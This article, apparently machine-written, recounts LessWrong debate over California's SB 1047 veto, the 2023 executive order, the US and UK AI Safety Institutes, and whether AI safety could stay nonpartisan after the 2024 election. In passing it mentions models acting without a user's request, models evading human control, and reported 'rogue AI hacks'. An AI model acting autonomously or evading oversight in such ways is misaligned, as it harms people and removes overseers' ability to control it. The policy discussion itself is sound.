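# The LessWrong debate on AI policy after the SB 1047 veto and the 2024 US election

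## The bill, the executive order and the two testing institutes

In the last three months of 2024, writers on the forum LessWrong argued over how governments should deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three events prompted the debate. On September 29, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have imposed safety duties on companies that train the largest models. On November 5, Donald Trump won the US presidential election. On November 19, the US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release test of a model, a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The writers disagreed about whether law should govern AI models or how people use them, whether AI safety could avoid becoming one party's cause, and how much people can learn from a government test.

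LessWrong opened in 2009 and grew out of the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher. Its official subject is better human reasoning, but the site's team writes on the welcome page that their main motive is to make powerful AI turn out well, and that many members decided years ago that AI would matter enormously for humanity. Members regularly discuss existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future.

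Much of the forum's policy discussion begins as cross-posts from newsletters, above all Zvi Mowshowitz's Don't Worry About the Vase. He publishes about five posts a week, one of them a very long digest of the week's AI news in which he quotes other people and answers them. The Substack version is primary, but LessWrong carries a full copy, as he explains in *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase*, and readers argue with it in the comments. His *AI #88* (2024), published between the veto and the election, is typical. It covers a White House memorandum and a draft Texas AI bill alongside invented sentences in medical transcripts and steps for setting up an AI agent that operates a computer. He tells his subscribers that he avoids heavily political topics as far as he can.

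### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), is an example of model-based regulation because it places duties on the developer of a powerful model, whatever anyone later uses it for. Because of the veto, the duties never took effect.

The bill applied only to "covered models", which it defined using a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the amount of computation used in training. Training had to take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The bill also applied to companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, which means adjusting its internal numbers by training it on more data, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

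Some invented prices show how the two parts interact. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations while cloud providers charge 75 cents per 10¹⁸ operations. The run costs $150 million, so the model is covered. A year later a second company trains a model with the same number of operations, but the price has dropped to 40 cents. Its run costs $80 million, so the model is not covered. As computing got cheaper, the dollar figure would increasingly have decided which models were covered. From 2027 a state agency was to update the operation counts every year, but it could not change the dollar figures, which moved only with inflation. Lowering the operation count would therefore not have brought a new model that cost $80 million to train under the bill.

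Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. Most of the bill depends on this protocol. The developer had to explain in it how it would take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", how it would test for that risk (including the risk from later modifications), and when it would order a full shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to follow the protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance, and review it every year. It also had to publish a copy, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and show the Attorney General the full text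 on request.

SB 1047 would have let developers choose which tests to run, but required them to "consider" industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the US AI Safety Institute.

Before releasing a model, or using it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, a developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill barred the developer from releasing or using the model. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement to the Attorney General. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Such an incident could be the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up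 the trained model) or a model acting without a user's request.

The bill defined three kinds of "critical harm" and also covered other harms of comparable severity. The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The third was harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially add to that software's ability to do the damage.

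To win a suit under the bill, the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties, for instance by failing to take reasonable care; a disaster alone was not enough. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The main civil penalty ran to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For the $150 million model above, that comes to $15 million and then $45 million. This penalty applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also ask for damages or, even if no one had been harmed, for a court order.

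The whistleblower section applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. A covered developer could not stop employees from reporting a breach of the rules to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. Employees had the same protection if they warned that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model fell below the bill's thresholds and nobody had broken any law. "Employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it to complain.

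The bill also covered operators of data center clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, a speed at which 10²⁶ operations take about eleven and a half days. When a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model, the bill would have required the operator to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the computing for, and to assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work.

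The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with five members appointed by the governor and four by legislative leaders. The governor's appointees would have been one member each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. The board would have had to approve the yearly updates to the compute thresholds, the rules for auditors and the state's guidance on preventing critical harm before they took effect.

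### The 2023 executive order

President Biden had signed his own order on AI on October 30, 2023. It covered far more ground than SB 1047 but required much less of the companies that train large models. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to collect reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control. A developer had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of its red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to bring out dangerous behavior. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the location and computing power of each cluster.

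Until the department wrote its own definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. It had no dollar threshold, so the second company in the example above would still have had to report to the federal government, even though it had no duty in California.

The reporting rules required developers to hand over test results but did not require them to pass a test. The order also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency inside the Commerce Department, 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

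### The two institutes

Britain had a testing team first. On November 2, 2023, after spending four months building up a Frontier AI Taskforce, the government made the group permanent as the AI Safety Institute (the UK AISI), according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), assigned it to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards, harm to society and signs that humans might lose control of them. The institute "is not a regulator", and it would not certify systems as safe or be responsible for release decisions. The paper also acknowledged that tests might miss the limits of what a model can do. In its third progress report, the institute announced that it had begun pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing models before their developers release them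 to the public.

The American institute (the US AISI) dates from the same week. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced that NIST would set it up at Biden's direction, to help the department carry out its tasks under the new order and to work with its British counterpart. In May 2024 the department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* added a plan for a global network of such institutes.

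Congress had not established the US AISI by law. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, explained in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that a department can reshape or close a body it created by administrative decision. More than 60 universities, companies and nonprofits asked congressional leaders to write the institute into law before the session ended, according to Public Knowledge's *Letter in Support of AI Safety Institute Authorization*. In ARI's *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*, the head of the technology trade association ITI also urged Congress to pass a bipartisan bill.

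The US AISI had no power to demand access to models, so it relied on voluntary agreements. On August 29, 2024, it announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release, do joint research on how to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with the UK AISI. The agreements are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so testing depended on the companies' continued willingness.

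Two months later, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) named the US AISI as the government's main contact for voluntary testing. It directed the institute to seek, within 180 days, to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies cooperated.

### From the bill's passage to December 2024

- August 28: The California Assembly passes SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.
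- August 29: The state Senate gives its final approval, 30 to 9. On the same day the US AISI announces its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- September 9: The bill goes to Newsom, as LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows.
- September 29: Newsom vetoes it, objecting that it singles out the largest models regardless of how people use them. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* has the same date.
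- October 24: Biden signs the national security memorandum.
- November 5: Trump wins the presidential election.
- November 19: The US AISI and the UK AISI publish their joint test of the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- December: Congress nears the end of its session with no law to authorize the US AISI. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* was still calling for one in March 2025.

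## Why the bill was vetoed, and whether to regulate models or uses

Newsom gave two main objections in his letter to the state Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give people "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Second, it ignored how people used a model, so the same rules would have applied whether a covered model was answering customer emails or helping to run a power grid. He wanted rules that drew on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, but he did not define the phrase.

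Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should regulate AI before a catastrophe happens, and he thought the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. The same day, he named three advisers to help the state write "guardrails" for AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment.

### The stated reasons and the suspected ones

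Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's objection that the bill left out smaller models. Newsom had warned only weeks earlier that the bill might have a "chilling effect", and a bill that also covered smaller developers would have had a larger one, making a veto more likely. Michael Cohen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, added that the governor could have told Wiener's office at any point that the bill did not go far enough. After the veto, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, the same people his reasoning would have brought under regulation.

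The bill's history also counts against the objection. An earlier draft covered models that a developer could expect to perform as well as those above the compute threshold. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), that clause had been removed under political pressure by the summer of 2024.

Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and a critic of the bill, took more of the letter at face value. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he warned readers not to assume that Newsom had given up on regulating AI. Newsom said he had signed 17 other AI bills that session, and his letter left room for California to become the country's main AI regulator. Ball himself thought the veto wise because SB 1047 combined liability, audits, whistleblower rules, customer checks at data centers and a public computing cluster, and only liability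 had received much public debate. He and Mowshowitz both expected Newsom to regulate more, and Mowshowitz denied only that Newsom would have signed a broader SB 1047.

Mowshowitz offered three other explanations, which could all be true: Newsom feared for the industry, the industry lobbied him successfully, or he did what he thought would help him become president.

Some evidence suggests that doubts about the bill were sincere. A few days before the veto, Newsom said he was worried about the open-source community especially. Michaël Trazzi, who made a documentary about the bill, met many startup founders who sincerely shared that worry. But some of the fear rested on false claims. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists the scope of the shutdown requirement among the points opponents misdescribed.

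On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described the lobbying in detail, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill. He ranked the investor Ron Conway first among the people to whom Newsom owed favors. Conway had rallied the technology industry against the 2021 attempt to recall the governor, gave $200,000 to that campaign, and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Alexander said he did not fully understand why Conway cared so much. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran the loudest public campaign, but Alexander doubted that it had the most political influence. According to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, the firm had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist. Trazzi traced the opponents' talking points from Andreessen Horowitz to Li, then to members of Congress, and then to Pelosi.

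The bill's opponents had access to Newsom, and he had reason to keep some of them happy. This doesn't show that they changed his mind, because a governor who honestly feared for the industry would have listened to the same people.

### What polls and share prices can settle

If Newsom vetoed the bill with his own political prospects in mind, he went against the polls. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, reported in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* that 59% of California voters supported the bill and 20% opposed it. Critics complained about AIPI's wording, so its director and Ball wrote a new question that described the bill and gave an argument from each side. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed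 it, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The lead had barely changed, from 39 points to 37, so AIPI's original wording probably had not created it.

Wording can still matter a great deal. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), the polling firm Bold Decision told voters that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. Only 28% then supported the bill, and 46% opposed it. This was a poor description of SB 1047, given the bill's cost thresholds. But the swing suggests that many people were reacting to the description they had just read rather than reporting a view they already held.

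In the poll that Ball helped to write, the supporters' lead fell to 26 points when the pollsters set out further arguments, and to 15 when they named prominent people and groups on each side. Mowshowitz accepted the objection that few voters had thought about the issue or cared much about it. Newsom could have signed the bill without angering most Californians, but they were unlikely to punish him for a veto.

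Mowshowitz used share prices to test a different claim, that SB 1047 would have done serious damage to the AI industry. If traders had believed this, AI shares should have jumped when the bill died. Alexander found that Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose about 0.5% on average, as did the Nasdaq index. Some people replied that traders had already expected the veto, but prediction markets still put the bill's chances at 33% the day before. Mowshowitz also checked September 17, when the bill's chances on Polymarket fell from 46% to 20%, and again found no unusual movement.

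This test could detect only a fairly large effect on a company's value. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion without the bill and $95 billion with it, and traders think a veto is 70% likely. They will value it at 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 95, or $98.5 billion, and the veto will raise that to $100 billion, a gain of about 1.5%. Large technology shares often move that much in a day for unrelated reasons, so the effect would be hard to see. If the bill would instead reduce the company's value by 30%, traders would value it at $91 billion before the veto, and the rise of almost 10% afterward would be easy to notice.

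The flat prices are therefore good evidence that traders did not expect SB 1047 to devastate the industry, but only weak evidence about a cost of a few percent. State rules can affect share prices. Alexander notes that Uber's rose 35% when Californians voted to undo the state's rules on gig work. The comparison with the Nasdaq is less helpful because Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet make up a large part of that index. Startups have no share price, but Alexander argued that harm to them would have hurt Nvidia, which sells them chips.

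### Models or uses

Mowshowitz took Newsom's complaint about uses more seriously. He thought it wrong but not absurd. It pointed toward use-based regulation, meaning rules that fall on particular applications of AI, such as hiring or medicine, whatever model people use. His case for regulating models instead runs roughly as follows:

1. The danger comes from a model's general ability. People can quickly turn a capable enough model to almost any task.
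2. Nobody can police those tasks once the model is out. Terrorists and hostile states ignore rules on use, and a future model that acted on its own might ignore them too.
3. Some of the resulting harm would be permanent, and a developer cannot take back a model that others have copied.
4. The duty to prevent such harm must therefore fall on the developer, before release.

Alexander argued that rules on uses are hard to police. If Meta trains a model and al-Qaeda adapts it for terrorism, a rule that binds only the final user could be enforced only against al-Qaeda.

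This argument is most convincing for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. When people can reach a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. The argument also assumes that developers can find dangerous abilities by testing, and that training compute indicates which models have them. Ashwinee Panda, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubted the second assumption. Developers increasingly train small models on the output of larger ones, which is called distillation, and Panda expected this to spread dangerous abilities to small models. Panda's argument is a respectable version of Newsom's worry, whatever Newsom's motive for raising it.

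The best-known argument on the other side comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. They point out that a phishing email can look exactly like an ordinary one, because the harm is in the linked page or the attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They would put most defenses where attacks arrive, such as in email filters. They make exceptions for content that is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children.

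Timothy Lee applied the idea to SB 1047 in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024). He imagined a 1984 law requiring chip manufacturers to certify that their chips posed no unreasonable risk. A manufacturer could not sensibly do this, because the same image sensor can go into a phone or a hidden camera. Similarly, no one can ask whether a model works under human supervision or can act in the physical world until a company builds it into a product. Lee also thought the bill came close to banning large open-weight models, since it made the original developer responsible for versions that other people modified.

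One of Lee's readers replied that by the time a regulator examines the finished product, copies of the model may be everywhere. The reader wrote that regulating products is enough if AI will only ever be as dangerous as computer chips, but that governments should treat models more like fissile material if AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Much of the dispute depends on which comparison is right. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about people misusing models, and thought their argument was weaker for accidents and other failures. Their argument barely addresses the case that most worries Mowshowitz, a highly capable model that pursues its own goals. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, sensibly argues that some precautions belong with the model and others with the product or its setting.

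Use-based rules can also be more burdensome than rules on models. Ball, who opposed SB 1047, feared them more than Mowshowitz did. Companies seeking California state contracts already had to document all their uses of generative AI, and he expected lawmakers to stretch terms like "high stakes" to cover most of the economy. Lee conceded that rules for products could easily be stricter than SB 1047.

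Ball and Mowshowitz both used the European Union's AI Act as a warning example. But a LessWrong commenter pointed out that the Act regulates models as well as uses. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, must test them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. Mowshowitz had written that the only alternatives he saw to model-level rules were an EU-style regime or essentially nothing. The EU has both kinds of rule, so choosing one does not exclude the other.

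### The lessons people drew

*A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, an opponent's letter celebrating the veto, concluded that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, wanted to keep the bill's basic approach, in which companies choose their own precautions and outsiders check them. They noted that negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care, so future debates could focus on what that care involves.

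Ball proposed splitting the bill and trying audits, whistleblower protection or transparency separately. Alexander was skeptical. He wrote that the big companies had fought SB 1047 even after its supporters weakened it, and that it was up to Ball to identify opponents who would accept a slightly weaker version.

Mowshowitz thought SB 1047 was probably the "most light touch bill that we were ever going to get", and he predicted that opponents who preferred use-based rules would come to regret opposing it.

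### SB 53 and the forecast

The first part of the forecast held true for a year, until Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, on September 29, 2025. The table compares the enacted text, from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with the bill he had vetoed.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning; no cost test |
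| Developers covered | All developers of covered models | All for basic duties; most others apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Before training | Security, means of shutdown, written protocol | No duties |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow; must meet a duty of reasonable care | Publish and follow; no such standard |
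| Release | Barred if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed with a published report |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who handle the risk of critical incidents |
| Main penalty | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |
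| Data centers | Must check large customers | No duties |

SB 53 is lighter than SB 1047 overall. For a model with $150 million of training compute, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, compared with $15 million under SB 1047. To win over opponents, legislators also dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. But SB 53 goes further in forbidding misleading statements about catastrophic risk and in requiring large developers to regularly summarize for the state the risks from their internal use of models.

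SB 53 is also model-based, although Mowshowitz had taken Li's appointment as a sign that Newsom would regulate uses. Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the bill drew on recommendations from the working group Newsom had convened.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 helps explain his veto of SB 1047. SB 53 sets the same threshold for training compute as SB 1047, exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, and applies regardless of how a model is used. Its preamble leaves less advanced models to possible later legislation. In 2025 Newsom accepted the features he had criticized in 2024, once the law required much less of developers. This suggests that the burden on the industry mattered more to him than the exemption for small models, though it doesn't show whether this reflected his own concern for the industry or the industry's influence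 on him. It also supports Ball's view that Newsom meant to regulate.

New York followed with the RAISE Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the version its legislature passed would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes. The maximum for repeat violations is $3 million in the later version described in Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The act is still stricter than SB 53 in some respects, requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state, and allowing regulators to write detailed rules.

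Texas chose use-based regulation, but its law was lighter than Ball and Mowshowitz had feared. A draft that circulated in late 2024 would have made companies assess the effects of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The final law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, dropped that duty for private companies. It mainly prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as self-harm or unlawful discrimination. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

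The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois had also enacted a frontier-model law by October 2026, and describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. So far these laws have survived a December 2025 federal order against state AI regulation.

Pressure for stricter rules has since grown. SB 53 did not cover an incident that *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes as an OpenAI hack. Wiener called this omission a mistake. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, a condition that SB 1047's reporting rule did not have.

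On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies by November 16 on mandatory outside verification, auditors stationed inside companies, and kill switches, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). California has passed laws on voluntary audits and a register of auditors, but no state law yet requires developers to be audited. By early December, the state's attorney general and a state senator had introduced a bill to impose "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Opponents of SB 1047 may still face heavier regulation, as Mowshowitz warned, but these proposals target the companies that build the models.

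## Whether AI safety could stay out of party politics after the election

LessWrong members often say that "politics is the mind-killer", meaning that people reason worse when their side has something at stake. The 2024 presidential race made it hard to stay out of politics because some members thought the winner might be in office when companies built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

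### The case for Harris

Shortly before the vote, a group of volunteers, many of them from AI safety circles, argued on the forum for spending money and time to elect Kamala Harris. They compared her with Trump on twelve traits they thought would matter in a president dealing with AGI. They favored Harris on eight and Trump on three, and could not decide on the last, appreciation of the risks from AI. Harris had talked mostly about present harms, though she once said AI might endanger humanity's existence. Trump had voiced some worries about deepfakes and nuclear weapons, and had promised to cancel the 2023 executive order.

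The case for Harris therefore rested more on Trump's character than on her AI policy. The volunteers pointed to his appetite for power, his attempt to overturn the 2020 election and his former advisers' low opinion of his judgment. But they credited him with getting unusual projects done, such as Operation Warp Speed, the Covid vaccine program.

They also estimated the size of the difference, using numbers they called extremely rough and made up. They gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 2032. If it did, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at 30% under Harris and 35% under Trump. A Harris victory would then lower the overall risk from 8.75% to 7.5%, or by 1.25 percentage points. They doubled this to 2.5 points to allow for other dangers, such as nuclear war. At $2,000 for each extra vote, $10 million would add 5,000 votes and, by their main estimate, have a 0.16%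 chance of changing the result. Multiplying that chance by the 2.5 points gives a reduction in risk of 0.004 percentage points for $10 million, which they thought compared well with other ways to donate.

The argument depends almost entirely on the gap between 30% and 35%. One commenter found those figures very shaky and said that guesses of 20% and 50% would make the case overwhelming, but that the reverse could easily be true. If the two original figures are swapped, the same arithmetic favors Trump. Another commenter asked whether AI companies would lobby a Harris administration to drop safety rules, as they had lobbied Democrats in California over SB 1047.

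Another commenter doubted that Trump's disregard for democratic norms was very relevant to AI risk. The post's author replied that a leader's hunger for power matters a great deal if he will control such a technology, and that democratic instincts might lead to good regulation, since the public seemed to want it. A different commenter argued that a less democratic United States might find it easier to stop dangerous AI, because fewer people would need convincing. When a reader cited the author's remark about public opinion, this commenter replied that telling pollsters you are worried is very different from accepting the shutdowns that would prevent extinction. The same commenter wished they had urged readers to downvote the post, because it encouraged readers to see even extinction risk as a contest between Democrats and Republicans. The volunteers had worried about this too, but expected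 one post to make little difference.

### A case addressed to Republicans

After Trump won, Mowshowitz thought the best safety argument in Trump's favor was that he and Vice President-elect JD Vance had a record of changing their minds. Their positions on AI might improve a lot as events overtook everyone and the dangers became clearer. Mowshowitz also thought a Republican president might be able to bring both parties together on the issue, much as Nixon could go to China.

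AE Studio, a company that does alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend), had already begun trying to persuade Republicans. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, which it published within two weeks of the election, describes its approach. The post starts from the claim that Republicans would govern during years that were almost certainly critical for AGI. When a commenter called this overconfident, the company replied that it meant developments crucial to AGI would come during Trump's term, though not necessarily AGI itself.

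They also claimed that Republicans would listen. Over several months they had met members of the House AI task force, senior congressional staff and think tank researchers. They explained how little anyone understands about how AI models work inside, and how predictably the models improve with scale. They then described security holes at major AI companies and Chinese theft of trade secrets. Once the lawmakers and staff understood this, they began suggesting measures themselves, including more money for the US AISI and preparations at the Pentagon.

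This account comes from AE Studio itself, and it doesn't name anyone or record what they did afterward. The company also had an interest in the outcome, because it works on neglected approaches to alignment and its clearest request was for a public and private research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project that would fund such approaches. The writers acknowledged this interest in a footnote. Because of it, they had at first held back from asking, until people advised them to be more direct.

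They thought few others were doing this outreach. In a survey AE Studio had run earlier that year, fewer than 2% of the alignment researchers and effective altruists (people in a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) identified as conservative. Commenters blamed this on the forum's early hostility to religion, social rules about transgender people's pronouns, or the culture of Berkeley. The writers considered it essential to approach a Republican office as one of its own, and very few people in these circles could do that.

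A self-described moderate who usually voted for conservatives and doubted that AI would kill everyone said part of the difficulty was that many conservatives took "alignment" to mean aligning AI with the left-leaning companies that made it rather than with its users. Vance had written in March 2024 that one of AI's biggest risks was a partisan group using it to spread left-wing bias, and that open source was the solution. The commenter thought AE Studio's pitch could work if it addressed this suspicion, and its writers agreed.

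### Whether safety pays for itself

AE Studio's third claim was that alignment research can make AI systems more capable. Researchers use "alignment tax" to mean the extra time, money or lost performance involved in making a system safe, and AE Studio hoped for a negative one. This mattered because AE Studio was sure that Republicans would not accept a significant positive tax. If safety made American AI better, the government could fund it without slowing anyone down, so AE Studio asked for research money and light rules instead of restrictions.

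The most detailed critic in the comments argued that, strictly speaking, the alignment tax can be zero but not negative. The tax compares the cheapest system of a given ability with the cheapest *aligned* system of the same ability. If the first costs $1 billion, the second can't cost less, because an aligned system that cost $900 million would itself be the cheapest system.

AE Studio was using the term more loosely, for techniques that make a system both safer and better. Such techniques exist. Training a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, also makes it more useful. But the critic's main objection still applies. The fact that some alignment research improves capability doesn't show that the research needed to control a far more powerful system will do so. Such a system would certainly be able to behave well, but getting it to do so reliably would be hard, and commercial pressure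 might not help. The critic thought it harmful to tell lawmakers that they would not need to slow AI down. The critic was also ready to bet at ten to one that Republicans would accept safety measures with significant drawbacks before research made safety a net advantage for the most dangerous systems.

Another reader supported a Manhattan Project for safety but worried about who would run it. Even if lawmakers funded the project out of real concern, an appointee more interested in beating China could use it mainly to build stronger AI.

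### The race with China

AE Studio urged Republicans to lead China in both AI capability and safety. It argued that an uncontrolled AGI built in America would threaten the country's sovereignty as much as a Chinese one. It also said that authoritarian governments respond better to strength than to accommodation, and that Xi Jinping apparently worried about losing control of AI too, though it advised some caution about such reports.

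One commenter answered with a dialogue about two drivers racing toward each other in a game of chicken. Each trusts his steering and plans to turn in time. But each has a reason to wait a little longer than the other, and the cars keep getting faster, so neither has enough margin left to turn safely. The commenter later added that China had shown no interest in racing and that American hawks were creating the contest.

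Others defended some of AE Studio's approach. One wrote that officials in both parties dismiss appeals to the good of the world as naive, so anyone proposing an agreement with China has to show that it serves American interests and that inspectors could verify it. Republican presidents had made such deals before. Reagan signed arms control agreements with the Soviet Union, and Trump's first administration helped broker the Abraham Accords between Israel and Arab states. A skeptic replied that neither was much like a deal with China, because the Soviet Union had been liberalizing and falling apart, and the Accords joined American partners against a common rival.

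The disagreement over China depends partly on the alignment tax, which is how much safety work slows AI development. If safety work made AI more capable, the country that did the most of it would also win the race, but if it slows development, doing it means losing ground in a close race. AE Studio's argument for American leadership in AI gave Republicans a reason to care about alignment, but also a reason to cut safety work short when a Chinese competitor was catching up.

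Another commenter objected to mentioning parties at all, saying that arguments designed to appeal to conservatives would put off someone else and that a sound argument should not need such tailoring. AE Studio replied that AI safety was already becoming partisan, noting that five Democrats and no Republicans had signed a recent letter asking OpenAI about its safety procedures.

### Was the 2023 executive order partisan?

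Mowshowitz and Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, disagreed over how partisan Biden's AI policy had been. Ball called the 2023 executive order an "everything bagel", meaning that its drafters had piled a broad liberal agenda on top of AI policy. AE Studio cited him to argue that Republicans were better placed to concentrate on technical problems. Mowshowitz found Ball's description bizarre. He thought the order was mainly meant to get basic reports from the largest developers and build up the government's expertise. He wrote that critics like Ball were presenting every attempt at regulation as a project of the left, and that this was teaching Republicans to reject safety along with everything else.

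Each was right about part of the order. It covered much more than frontier models, and the reporting rules that Mowshowitz cared about were a small part of the text. But those rules were among its few firm requirements for private companies. Mowshowitz conceded that NIST's separate, voluntary framework for managing AI risk contained material that didn't belong there. He advised the new administration to rewrite the framework, the order and Biden's national security memorandum, keeping the parts about expertise and transparency.

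By then the Republican Party had largely settled its position. Its platform called Biden's executive order on AI dangerous and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", as Transformer reported in a survey of what Trump and his circle had said about AI. The survey also noted that AI policy in Trump's first term had been remarkably similar to Biden's, and found that Trump's advisers disagreed about regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen opposed it, while Elon Musk had supported SB 1047 and wanted a body that could warn about what companies were building.

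### Mowshowitz's tests for Trump

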